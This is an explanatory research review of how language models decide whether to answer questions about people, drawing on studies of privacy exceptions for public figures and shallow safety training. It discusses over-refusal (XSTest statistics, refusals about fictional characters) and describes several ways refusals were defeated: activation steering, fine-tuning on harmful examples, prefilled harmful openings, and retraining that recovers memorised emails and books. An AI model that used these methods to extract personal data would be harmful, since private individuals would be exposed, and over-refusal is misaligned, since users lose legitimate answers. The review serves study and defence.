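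Without steering, the model refused most often when asked about obscure real athletes, even though it had never seen the invented names. With only 42 names in each group, this difference could be chance. Among the well-known athletes, when one the model refused to describe was paired with one it described, the refused athlete scored lower on a measure of familiarity in about 95% of pairs. Within the other two groups, familiarity hardly predicted refusal, although activity in late layers predicted it very well. Familiarity in the middle layers thus seems to be one input to a decision that the model completes later.

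These effects are strong, but Brzezinka tested steering on only one model and only on athletes. He calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, and he applied it throughout the answer rather than only while the model processed the question. The experiment shows that changing the model's familiarity signal can control refusal, but the signal may have less influence when it isn't altered.

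Li and Shi studied what makes people known to models. Their score, NameRank, counts a model as recognising someone only if it can state at least one specific, correct fact beyond those given in the question. This requires more than the internal response to a name. Models are instructed in the question to reply "unknown" if they do not recognise the person.

Achievement alone was a poor guide to whether models had memorised anything about a person. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, meaning that about one model in eight had memorised something about them, while ordinary working researchers averaged 0.40. Nearly every model had memorised something about winners of the Nobel Prize and of the top prizes in mathematics and computing. People credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a widely read technical document, averaged only 0.09. Li and Shi's explanation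 is that models learn people's names through distinctively named work, such as a method or a prize-winning paper, and that a title or a place in a long list of contributors adds little.

The person or thing named accounted for 56% of the variation in NameRank's verdicts, and the choice of model for only 9%. Different models therefore recognise largely the same people and things. If one model declines a question about an obscure person and another invents a biography, the cause is more likely to be a difference in their training to decline than a large difference in their knowledge.

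### Why some models never decline

Brzezinka's results show how large that difference in training can be. He collected 1,600 answers from the largest model in each of his four families. Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B never refused, even for invented names, although probes could detect familiarity in all three models' activations. Gemma-4 refused 44% of the questions about real entities and 62% of those about invented ones.

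The three models that never refused still gave wrong answers. Qwen3-14B was nearly always wrong about the Polish entities, and was right only 16% of the time even in the most popular group. Bielik-11B was right 6% of the time in the least popular group and 68% in the most popular. These models apparently had the signal but had not learned to act on it. Qwen3-14B's refusal rate of zero cannot mean that strong memories overcame its caution, because it had few correct memories and answered even when it had none.

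A developer may or may not build a default refusal like Claude 3.5 Haiku's into a model. Without one, recognising a name has no refusal to switch off. The model still gives better answers about familiar names, because it is more likely to have learned the facts, but it doesn't answer questions about them more often. A study of refusal rates would miss this difference if it included only models that never decline.

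### Do safety refusals use the same mechanism?

The evidence so far concerns knowledge refusals, but the override hypothesis is about refusals learned in safety training. Recognising a name could help overcome these only if both kinds of refusal depend on some of the same internal mechanisms.

Work on directions in fact began with safety refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful requests with those on harmless ones:

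refusal direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it, or removing it from the activations, made them answer harmful ones. For a time, refusal seemed as if it might depend on one simple internal signal. Arditi's team had not studied missing knowledge, so it was still unclear whether "I don't know" answers depended on the same signal.

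Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for safety, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions. They built pairs of prompts that shared a sentence pattern, because Arditi's harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and might differ in style and topic as well as in harm. For missing knowledge, they paired a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with one about who wrote an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. For safety, they paired a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a request for one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

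They calculated each direction from 64 such pairs, working mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Steering the middle layers with each of the three directions changed how often the model declined. They measured the overlap between directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between the most effective knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, an angle of 79 degrees. Random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine much closer to 0, but the two directions are still mostly distinct.

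Even this modest overlap meant that steering with the knowledge direction also affected safety refusals, and vice versa. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The model first said that it could not recall the character, but after they subtracted the safety direction, it confidently named an invented actress.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that shared a topic and format. For example, all four prompts in a set might ask how to find a phone number, but for different targets. One target was fictional, so the model had no information about it, and another was real and sensitive, so the model should withhold the information. Each of these prompts was paired with a similar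 one that the model could safely answer. In three open models and retrained versions of them, the cosine between the knowledge and safety directions reached 0.70–0.79, an angle of roughly 40 degrees.

The difference between 0.19 and 0.70–0.79 is large, but the studies measured different things. Son and colleagues used the same topics for both kinds of refusal, kept only prompts on which all the models behaved as intended, and reported the layer where the directions were most similar. Itai and colleagues took their knowledge questions from general trivia and their safety requests from a collection of harmful instructions, and they got 0.19 by comparing directions from two different layers. Each of these choices could widen the gap. Both studies used small models, so it is unknown how much the directions overlap in the largest current models.

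Son and colleagues also found that the overlap was uneven. A probe trained to detect safety refusals correctly identified knowledge refusals 80–86% of the time, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals only 58–63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The two kinds of refusal were most distinct in the last layers, where their shared direction promoted words such as "sorry". The differences there concerned availability and uncertainty for knowledge refusals, and legality and privacy for safety refusals. Son and colleagues propose that the decision to refuse forms first and the grounds for it are determined afterwards. If so, the reason a model gives may depend on a later step than the refusal itself.

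Safety refusals appear to start differently. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, such as bombs or computer hacking, activate more general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. They suggest that the model learns about the separate dangers in pre-training and that later training connects them. A question can trigger this process however familiar its subject is. For example, recognising a famous chemist would not by itself make a request for a nerve agent recipe seem harmless.

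The overlap provides a possible mechanism for the override account. If recognising a name suppresses something that both kinds of refusal share, fame could weaken a privacy refusal as a side effect. One could test this by asking for a person's home address while steering the model to treat the name as familiar or unfamiliar. None of these experiments did that. Lindsey and colleagues asked about sports and papers, and Ferrando and colleagues explicitly excluded safety-based refusals.

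Brzezinka's work comes closest, because it compares Gemma-4's refusals about people and cities. The model refused 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of those about real cities. He attributes this difference to a policy of caution about biographies that operates on top of the model's knowledge. If he is right, steering towards familiarity overrode a learned policy as well as any signal that the name was unfamiliar, because it eliminated refusals about athletes. But cities may also be easier to describe. The model can correctly answer "What is this place?" with "a town in Poland" without having stored anything about the town, whereas a question about a person usually needs at least a profession. Repeating the experiment with equally specific questions about people and cities would show how much of the caution depends on the subject being a person.

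## The exception for public figures in privacy rules

According to the permission account, a chat model that gives a president's date of birth is following its safety training, not overriding a privacy rule.

### The argument, premise by premise

The account depends on five premises:

1. The model can recall the fact.
2. Safety training taught it to withhold some personal information, not to avoid talking about people altogether.
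3. The rule it learned makes an exception for facts about public figures that are widely known and unlikely to do harm.
4. The model applies this exception when it answers.
5. The fact in question falls under the exception.

If all five conditions hold, the answer complies with safety training, so memory hasn't overridden it. The model needs its memory to answer correctly, but memory doesn't determine whether it may answer.

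There is rarely any doubt that a model can recall the best-known facts about the most famous people. Developers do not remove all personal details from their training data, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its material incidentally contains personal information, such as names. Published rules can show what developers wanted safety training to teach, but not what a model learned from it. The permission and override accounts disagree about what the model learned. On the override account, a developer may well have written an exception for public figures, but the model learned only a general reluctance to discuss people, which a strong enough memory overcomes.

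### What OpenAI permits

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells them to refuse requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if anyone could find it on the web. They may share information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". OpenAI adds that what counts as private or sensitive depends partly on context.

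The general prohibition goes back at least to the May 2024 draft, from which Virtualization Review (2024) quoted the same opening words. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning privacy. The October 2025 wording is therefore probably still in force, although both updates included small edits that OpenAI did not list.

OpenAI gives the privacy rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor the companies that build products on its models can switch it off. Because the exception is part of the same rule, a model that gives out a mayor's office number is still following the rule.

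OpenAI also treats too much caution as an error. In its example about the mayor of Toronto, a model breaks the rules if it withholds the office number on the grounds that it can't share private information even about public figures. This would be an over-refusal, a policy refusal of a question that the developer's rules allow. When the model rightly withholds the mayor's personal number, it should still offer the office's contact details.

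The office number would be acceptable even if it didn't belong to someone famous. OpenAI also wants its models to list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, although few people outside Plano will have heard of them. Such agents normally advertise these details to attract customers. By contrast, a model should refuse to give the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's staff, even if someone has leaked them online. The rule would still apply even if a leaked number appeared many times in the training data and the model had memorised it well.

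The rule also depends on where the information comes from. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, OpenAI wants the model to produce one, because the user already has the numbers. The rule therefore restricts what a model may supply from its weights or from a search, so an experiment that pastes the private fact into the question would not test the rule.

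The table applies the two conditions for public figures to a senior politician. Only the rows on phone numbers follow OpenAI's own examples.

| Fact | Generally public? | Could disclosure cause harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Yes | Unlikely | Answer |
| Office phone number | Yes | Unlikely | Answer |
| Personal phone number | No | Yes | Decline |
| Home address | Sometimes | Yes | Decline |
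| Sexual orientation, if the politician has discussed it in interviews | Yes | Disputable | Unclear |

A public role justifies sharing facts about that role, but not facts that would let a stranger find the person's home. The Chinese benchmark Flames likewise includes a case that treats a celebrity's home as protected. Official residences are different. The White House, for example, is also a workplace, and its location is public knowledge.

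OpenAI cautions that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document and that the public version may leave out some details. The document is good evidence that the company intends an exception for public figures, but only tests can show whether its models apply one.

### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. The company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. It thinks rules make most sense where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

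One of Anthropic's reasons is its belief that training a model on a narrow behaviour often affects how the model behaves much more broadly. Its example is a model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the user's interest. Such a model might learn to put covering itself ahead of the user's needs. Similarly, a model trained to refuse every request for a phone number might refuse to give the number of the mayor's office, or even a customer service line.

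A model with good judgement could weigh how widely known a fact is against the harm of repeating it, without needing a list of public figures. It would usually answer ordinary questions about famous people. This version of the permission account is harder to test, because nobody can say in advance exactly which questions such a model should refuse.

Anthropic's rules for its users are more specific. According to the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, users may not misuse or collect private information such as "non-public contact details" and health data. Although this clause applies to users rather than to Claude's answers, it draws much the same line as OpenAI's example. It would cover a mayor's personal number, however famous the mayor, but not the office's published number.

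### Public figures and fictional characters in XSTest

Researchers were testing how models handle such questions before OpenAI published its rule. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, written to find models that refuse too much. Of these, 25 ask for information about public figures and institutions, such as Queen Elizabeth II's date of birth. Another 25 ask for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The researchers also slightly edited the harmless questions to create 200 harmful ones, 25 of which concern privacy.

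They put the questions to GPT-4 and to two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They tested the open models with and without a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that emphasised safety. They read every answer and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A reply that only suggested an alternative counted as a full refusal. The table gives the combined percentage of full and partial refusals.

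| Model | Public figures and institutions | Fictional characters | All harmless questions | All harmful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with safety prompt | 12 + 0 | 44 + 36 | 38 + 21.6 | 99.5 + 0.5 |
| Llama 2 without | 4 + 0 | 16 + 28 | 14 + 15.6 | 97.5 + 2.5 |
| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 0 + 0 | 8 + 40 | 9.6 + 9.2 | 87.5 + 9 |
| Mistral 7B without | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0.8 + 0.8 | 23.5 + 12.5 |
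| GPT-4 | 8 + 4 | 52 + 4 | 6.4 + 2 | 97.5 + 2 |

Llama 2 with its safety prompt, the most cautious model, answered 22 of the 25 questions about public figures, its best result in any category. It never fully complied with a harmful question, so it must have refused all 25 harmful privacy questions at least in part. The same is true of GPT-4, because its only lapse on the harmful questions was about people on benefits. Both models separated permitted privacy questions from forbidden ones, as the permission account predicts. However, a model that simply answered whatever it had memorised might produce much the same split, because it is far more likely to have memorised a queen's birthday than a private person's details.

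Comparing the same model with and without a system prompt is more informative, because the prompt doesn't change the weights that store the memorised facts. Without a system prompt, Mistral refused almost no harmless questions and complied with most harmful ones. It showed so little caution that memorised facts can hardly have been what led it to answer questions about public figures it would otherwise have refused. With the safety prompt, it fully refused 87.5% of the harmful questions and at least partly refused 48% of the questions about fictional characters, but it answered every question about public figures and institutions. Either the model treated these questions as an exception, or it had memorised the facts strongly enough to answer despite the prompt.

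The safety prompt increased Llama 2's refusals about public figures and institutions from one to three. When asked where Rishi Sunak's office was, the model replied that it could not give the office location of any specific individual. Sunak was the British prime minister at the time, and 10 Downing Street is a famous address. Caution may have kept the model from giving a fact it had memorised, or it may have seen little text linking Sunak to the address, because he had taken office only in October 2022. Röttger and colleagues think that in such cases the model paid too much attention to what the question asked for and too little to whom it was about.

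GPT-4's refusals of harmless questions were almost all about privacy. Of its 16 full refusals, 13 concerned fictional characters and two concerned public figures or institutions. Including partial refusals, it refused three questions about public figures or institutions. Two of these asked for email addresses for Britain's National Health Service and Samsung's customer service, so at most one was about a person.

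GPT-4 flatly refused about half of the questions about fictional characters, although these characters have no privacy to protect. It must have recognised many of them, and it sometimes treated the question as harmless, explaining, for instance, that Garfield has no immigration status because he is a cartoon cat. The refusals count against the idea that recognising a name is enough to prevent a privacy refusal. They don't count against the override account, because there is usually no real password or social security number for the model to have memorised.

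Röttger and colleagues attribute most failures on XSTest to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to words that mostly appeared in harmful requests during safety training. This could also explain some of the successes. A model that has learned to refuse requests for passwords and social security numbers will wrongly refuse such requests about fictional characters and correctly answer a question about the Queen's birthday, even if it has learned nothing about public figures. XSTest therefore provides only weak evidence that these models had learned an exception for public figures.

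The test has other limits. Any attempt at an answer counted as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so the results do not separate memorised facts from fabrications. With 25 questions in a category, a single answer changes the rate by four percentage points. The models are also several generations old. They date from 2023, before the *Model Spec*, so its wording cannot explain what GPT-4 did.

### One sensitive question about 863 people

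XSTest's questions about public figures covered public facts. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025), researchers at Huawei in Munich, later tested a more sensitive subject in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*. They asked seven open models one plain question about the sexual orientation of each of 863 public figures. To compile the list, they had GPT-4o-mini name people whose orientation is publicly known, and two annotators then removed repeated, ambiguous and invented entries.

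Another model, Gemma 9B, labelled each answer "disclosed" if it stated an orientation, "refused" if it declined on privacy or ethical grounds, "unavailable" if the answering model said it could not verify or access the information, and "ambiguous" if it was vague. Three human judges checked 250 answers labelled as refusals and 250 labelled as disclosures. Their majority verdict matched the label for 98% of the refusals and 92.8% of the disclosures, so labelling errors cannot explain large differences between the models.

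Disclosure ranged from 1.5% to 84% of the 863 people, depending on the model. Nakka and colleagues suggest that the training data may differ, and that developers probably also trained the models to treat sensitive attributes differently. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 gave substantially different results even though Meta developed both.

Every model received the same question about the same people, so fame can't explain the differences between models. Differences in which names they recognise are unlikely to explain much either, since Li and Shi found that models largely recognise the same ones. Differences in what they recall are harder to rule out, because the survey did not establish which facts each model could recall.

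The strictest model disclosed the fact for 13 of the 863 people, or 1.5%. If it could recall the fact for even 100 people, it withheld at least 87 of those facts. So unless it remembered almost nothing, its training to decline largely determined the outcome. Unusually strong memory may have overcome that training in the 13 disclosures, but checking this would require knowing how well the model remembered each person.

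At the other extreme, 84% corresponds to about 725 people. The "disclosed" label applies whenever the model stated an orientation, whether or not it was correct, so a model could reach this rate by guessing. Even correct answers would not show that memory had overridden a rule, because a model that answers this often may never have learned to decline the question, or its developer may regard such facts as public.

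The rest of the paper shows that people with access to a model's weights can defeat these refusals. Some of the resulting answers contained true personal details, which suggests that the models had stored these facts but refused to give them.

The simplest version of the permission account does not easily explain why a single model answers about some public figures but not others. Group sizes from later in Nakka and colleagues' study imply approximate disclosure rates of at most 11% for Llama 2 7B, 59–65% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63–69% for GLM-4 9B. A model applying one fixed rule about this attribute to public figures should have answered about all of them or none, but Qwen and GLM answered about only some. Some of their other replies may have truthfully said that the model didn't know, but both models also refused on privacy grounds for some people. Only the name changed between questions, so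 something the model associated with the name must have affected whether it answered, perhaps how familiar the name was, how well the model remembered the fact, or how openly the person had discussed it.

### Does the exception depend on recognition?

To apply an exception for public figures, a model must first determine whether the person is one. If it has no search tool and the question contains only a name, it must rely on what it learned about that name in pre-training. The exception may therefore depend on the same familiarity signal that switches off the default "I don't know". If so, permission and recognition would be compatible explanations, because the model would use recognition to determine whether the exception applied.

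In one refusal that Nakka and colleagues published, the reason given for not stating someone's orientation was that the person was a private individual who had not disclosed it. The study's list was meant to contain only public figures whose orientation is publicly known, so this reason was very probably false. The model may have failed to recognise the name and applied the rule for private people, or it may have recognised the name and produced a stock refusal anyway.

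If the exception depends on whether the model recognises a person, it will sometimes protect public figures and expose private individuals. Brzezinka found that the familiarity signals of multilingual models hardly tracked how well known people were in Poland. Such a model might treat a Polish celebrity as a private person and refuse to give their date of birth, even though any Polish newspaper would print it.

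Recognising a name can't be the whole explanation, however. In OpenAI's Toronto example, the user asks for "my mayor's" number without giving a name, but the word "mayor" shows that the person holds public office. To give the office number but withhold the mobile number, a model must also have learned which kinds of facts to protect.

Telling the two accounts apart requires questions about people who are either familiar to the model or public figures, but not both. One possible source is the emails of Enron, a collapsed American energy company, which are part of a widely used collection of training text. Some ordinary Enron employees never had a public role, but their names may appear many times in a model's training data. If familiarity alone determines whether a model answers, it should answer questions about these employees as readily as questions about a politician whose name is equally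 familiar. If the model has learned an exception for public roles, it should refuse more often for the employees.

A cleaner experiment would use invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did to study learning. Researchers could add made-up biographies to the pre-training data, half about mayors and half about private individuals, and repeat each the same number of times. The model should recognise the names and recall the facts about equally well for both groups. After ordinary safety training, the researchers would ask the model for each person's date of birth, giving only the name. The permission account predicts more privacy refusals for the private individuals, while the recognition account predicts no difference between the groups.

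Another approach is to post-train the same base model twice, once with examples that allow ordinary facts about public figures and once with examples that decline to give such facts about anyone. If both copies still answered questions about celebrities, the answers would not depend on the exception. If only the copy trained with the exception answered, the permission account would be right for that model. The training examples would have to exclude the celebrities used in the test, since otherwise the models might only have learned how to respond to particular names.

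## Does safety training erase facts or only hold them back?

The exception for public figures explains many answers without any conflict between memory and training. The override account covers the remaining cases, in which a model states a fact it was trained to withhold. The usual argument for this account is that pre-training uses vastly more text than safety training, so safety training may change the model only superficially, and the facts may resurface.

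Safety training could suppress a memorised fact, leaving it in the weights but keeping it out of answers, or erase it so that it can't resurface. Ordinary safety training very probably only suppresses facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which post-training largely preserved the places where a model stores facts. Nakka and colleagues got true personal details out of models that had refused to give them. But a suppressed fact may never reach a user, so the override account is right only if suppression fails in ordinary use, and fails more often for famous people.

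### Safety in the first few words

A developer may need to change very little to make a model refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A token is the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to the chat versions of two open models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

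To test how much depends on these openings, the researchers started the base models' replies with them. Without an opening supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model learns in pre-training that text that starts as a refusal normally continues as one. Safety training can therefore produce refusals just by making a few opening words more likely.

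Qi and colleagues then compared base and chat models token by token. They took harmful answers written by a manipulated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed both models the first part of each answer, and recorded how the two models' predictions for the next token differed. At position k the difference is

D(k) = Σ P_chat(t) × log[P_chat(t) / P_base(t)],

where the sum runs over every token t that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If only two openings were possible, and the chat model chose "I" 98% of the time and the base model 2% of the time, it would be about 3.7.

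In both model families, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest of it much as the base model did. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' replies with more and more tokens from a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Further training on a set of 100 harmful examples raised the rate for Llama 2's chat model from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, and the model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

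Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example answers do not naturally write a reply that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the training can rarely correct what comes after one. When the researchers added examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, safety training affected later parts of the reply too.

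None of these requests asked for facts about people, which matters because a personal fact is shorter than a harmful answer. If a user asks when a politician was born, the date comes within the first few tokens, where safety training has the most effect. A shallow change could therefore be enough to stop the model from giving a date or phone number, however well it has memorised it.

Safety training may be less effective at holding back facts in long answers. A biography begins with a name and a profession, so nothing at the start prompts a refusal. About 200 tokens later, the model could name an illness that it would decline to name if asked directly. Researchers could test this by comparing direct questions with requests for biographies of the same people. If Qi and colleagues' explanation applies here too, the form of the request should strongly affect what the model discloses, even when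 fame stays the same.

Safety training can also be made less shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordering the training examples in stages raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 to 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training on the same three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harmfulness grows stronger as a harmful reply goes on. The signal is much clearer at the special markers that open the assistant's turn than in the words of the reply, so it may be present even when the model continues a harmful reply.

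### The compression argument

A more general theory treats later training as something that pre-training data can push back against. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, start from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. The expected length of the compressed text, in bits, is

length = Σ −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens).

A token the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict its data is therefore the same as training it to compress that data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and Ji and colleagues argue that it compresses the larger dataset better.

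Their theorem involves three datasets. D₁ is the large pre-training collection, D₂ is the smaller set used for alignment (training a model to behave as its developer wants), and D₃ is a still smaller set that disturbs the model afterwards. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. With γ₁ and γ₂ as normalised measures of how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the claim is

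dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl), for very large k and very small l.

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a little extra training changes the fit to the alignment data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further. They call the tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour elasticity.

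The proof needs strong assumptions. It represents all text as strings of zeros and ones, which form a branching tree, and assumes that a model captures only the top layers of the tree, with larger models reaching deeper. It also assumes that the datasets are independent. Their branch probabilities are assumed to follow Pareto distributions with identical parameters, so that a few branches are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers use them one after another.

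Ji and colleagues define normalised γ as a constant minus the compressed length per unit of text, so a smaller γ means worse compression, but they interpret it as better. In their theorem both γ₁ and γ₂ rise, so on a literal reading the disturbance would improve the fit to both datasets. The claim that alignment wears off faster therefore rests more on the experiments than on the mathematics.

Ji and colleagues tested whether a model moves back towards its pre-trained state more easily than away from it. They trained three Llama models on instructions, truthful answers or safe conversations, and saved each model at three stages. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. Training on the earlier version's answers gave the lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against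 0.1721. The lower error might only mean that the earlier answers were easier to predict.

The second experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer, but their safety declined faster before levelling off. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on positive film reviews and then on negative ones. Larger models and models with more pre-training data also lost the trained behaviour faster at first. Models trained on negative reviews first and then on positive ones also reverted, so the effect isn't limited to good behaviour.

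Elasticity is relevant to a question about a public figure only if somebody trains the model again. A chat model's weights don't change while a user talks to it, so the theorem doesn't predict that the model will reveal a well-known fact during a conversation. The theorem also compares whole datasets and has no term for how often a particular person appears in them. Wei and colleagues' idea of "competing objectives" applies more directly to ordinary use, because it attributes failures of safety training to conflicts with other things a model has learned to do, such as following instructions.

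### Private data that came back without being retrained

Developers train their models again, often for reasons unrelated to privacy. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested what such training does to facts a model has memorised but rarely gives. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares each answer with the correct one and rewards a match. The training set had 1,052 questions about little-known facts, including birthdays, but no email addresses.

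The researchers asked three chat models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails, both before and after this training. They had first removed addresses that a model could easily guess from the name, such as those in the form firstname.surname. They also asked each model to list any Enron addresses it could.

| Model | Addresses recalled, before and after | Real addresses listed without a name, before and after | Refusals, before and after |
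|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5%, 5.0% | 0, 16 | 86.3%, 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0%, 13.5% | 5, 65 | 12.9%, 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5%, 37.0% | 50, 83 | 8.8%, 8.8% |

The "after" figures come from the best point in each training run, so they may slightly overstate the typical effect. Still, the gains are large, and a drop in refusals can't explain them in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose refusal rate did not change. In the two Qwen models, the refusal rate fell by five to six percentage points, which could explain part of the gains.

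As a control, Zhang and Mireshghallah included 100 invented employees with made-up addresses, and recall of these decoys stayed at zero throughout. This check is weaker than it seems, because even a model that freely invented addresses would almost never produce the exact one chosen for a fictional person. The addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed without being given a name are better evidence. About 82% of them were genuine both before and after, so the model had not simply become more likely to make up addresses.

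Before the extra training, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused fewer than one request in ten but produced fewer than one address in six. So poor recall of the kind Calderon and colleagues measured, rather than safety training, had probably kept it from giving most of the addresses it produced later. The extra training seems to have made memorised facts easier to recall without much changing the model's tendency to refuse.

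Most of the people in the Enron emails are not public figures, and Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only one type of personal data. But the training rewarded the recall of obscure facts, including birthdays, so it would presumably also improve recall of facts about minor public figures. A new version of a model might start giving a little-known politician's date of birth even though nobody had changed its privacy rules. A user could easily think that the memorised fact had overridden the model's safety training.

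### Suppressed books

Suppression is easier to see with copyrighted novels. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) asked models to write passages from plot summaries and compared the results with the real books. They measured the share of a book's words that fell within runs of at least five matching words over 100 attempts per passage, excluding words already in the summary.

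Meta has published both a base and a chat version of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could test the same books at different stages of training. The base model reproduced up to 92.0% of a book, while the chat model reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%. Further training on only Haruki Murakami's novels raised the chat model's figure to between 49.7% and 80.3%, and the recovery extended to two novels in French.

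In tests on *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which were almost certainly in the pre-training data, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Training on machine-written stories, which were not in that data, had little effect and recovered almost no long passages, so practice at expanding summaries does not explain the recovery. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that the extra training restored the models' access to text they had already stored.

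The models had stored more of the famous books. The more ratings a book had on the review site Goodreads, the more of it the retrained models reproduced, with a rank correlation of 0.70. GPT-4o as OpenAI released it reproduced only 7.4% of a book on average, mostly in short phrases, and never more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 books. After retraining, it reproduced 85.9% of *Twilight* and 79.2% of *The Hunger Games*. Suppression had therefore held until retraining changed the weights, even for bestsellers the model had memorised much of. On the override account, one would expect the most famous books to have appeared in the model's output before retraining as well.

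The comparison with public figures is loose. GPT-4o followed the plot summary in its own words rather than refusing these requests. A model can likewise give the facts in a biography without repeating its sentences. Post-training also includes more than safety training, so the drop between Llama's base and chat versions may not come from safety training alone.

### Adding privacy to preference training

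The obvious way to suppress personal facts more strongly is to add more examples. Yang, Liu and Li (2026) did this with two small Gemma models in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*. They invented 100 private identifiers and wrote pairs of answers in which one answer revealed an identifier and the preferred one did not. They mixed 269, 538 or 1,076 of these pairs with 1,000 ordinary pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

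The privacy examples made the identifiers less probable. In the larger, two-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability of each hidden token fell from −7.3 to between −11.8 and −31.9. The models' preference for helpful answers hardly changed. The smaller model's preference for harmless answers weakened with every increase in privacy examples, from 46.1% to 42.7% of pairs, but the larger model showed no steady decline.

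We can learn little from this about memorised facts, because the comparison model was not trained on the identifiers and so could not have memorised them. Yang and colleagues also tested the same 100 identifiers that they had used to build the training examples, so we don't know whether a model would learn to protect other identifiers. An experiment on public figures would have to start with facts that the model has demonstrably memorised.

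### Teaching a model to refuse by name

Researchers have run that experiment in work on machine unlearning, which tries to make a model lose specific knowledge without retraining it from scratch. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called RETURN for this purpose. It has 20 questions about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, whose names come from the questions that Mallen and colleagues had collected.

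The researchers first asked Llama 3 8B all the questions and kept the 466 people for whom it got at least 80% right. These people averaged about 68,600 page views a month, against 36,800 for the others. They then chose about a tenth of the 466 as people the model should stop discussing. They trained it on half of the questions about each person and tested it on the other half.

A simple method is to train the model to answer "I don't know", but the model may learn to give this answer about everyone. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore put the name into the refusal, as in "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the person's name. They also swapped names between questions. For example, they changed a question about the nationality of the poet Robert Burns to ask about the comedian Darrell Hammond, and trained the model to refuse to discuss Hammond. When an altered question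 named someone the model should still discuss, they used the model's original answer to that question.

The researchers scored the results as follows:

forget score = 1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before), for people to be forgotten

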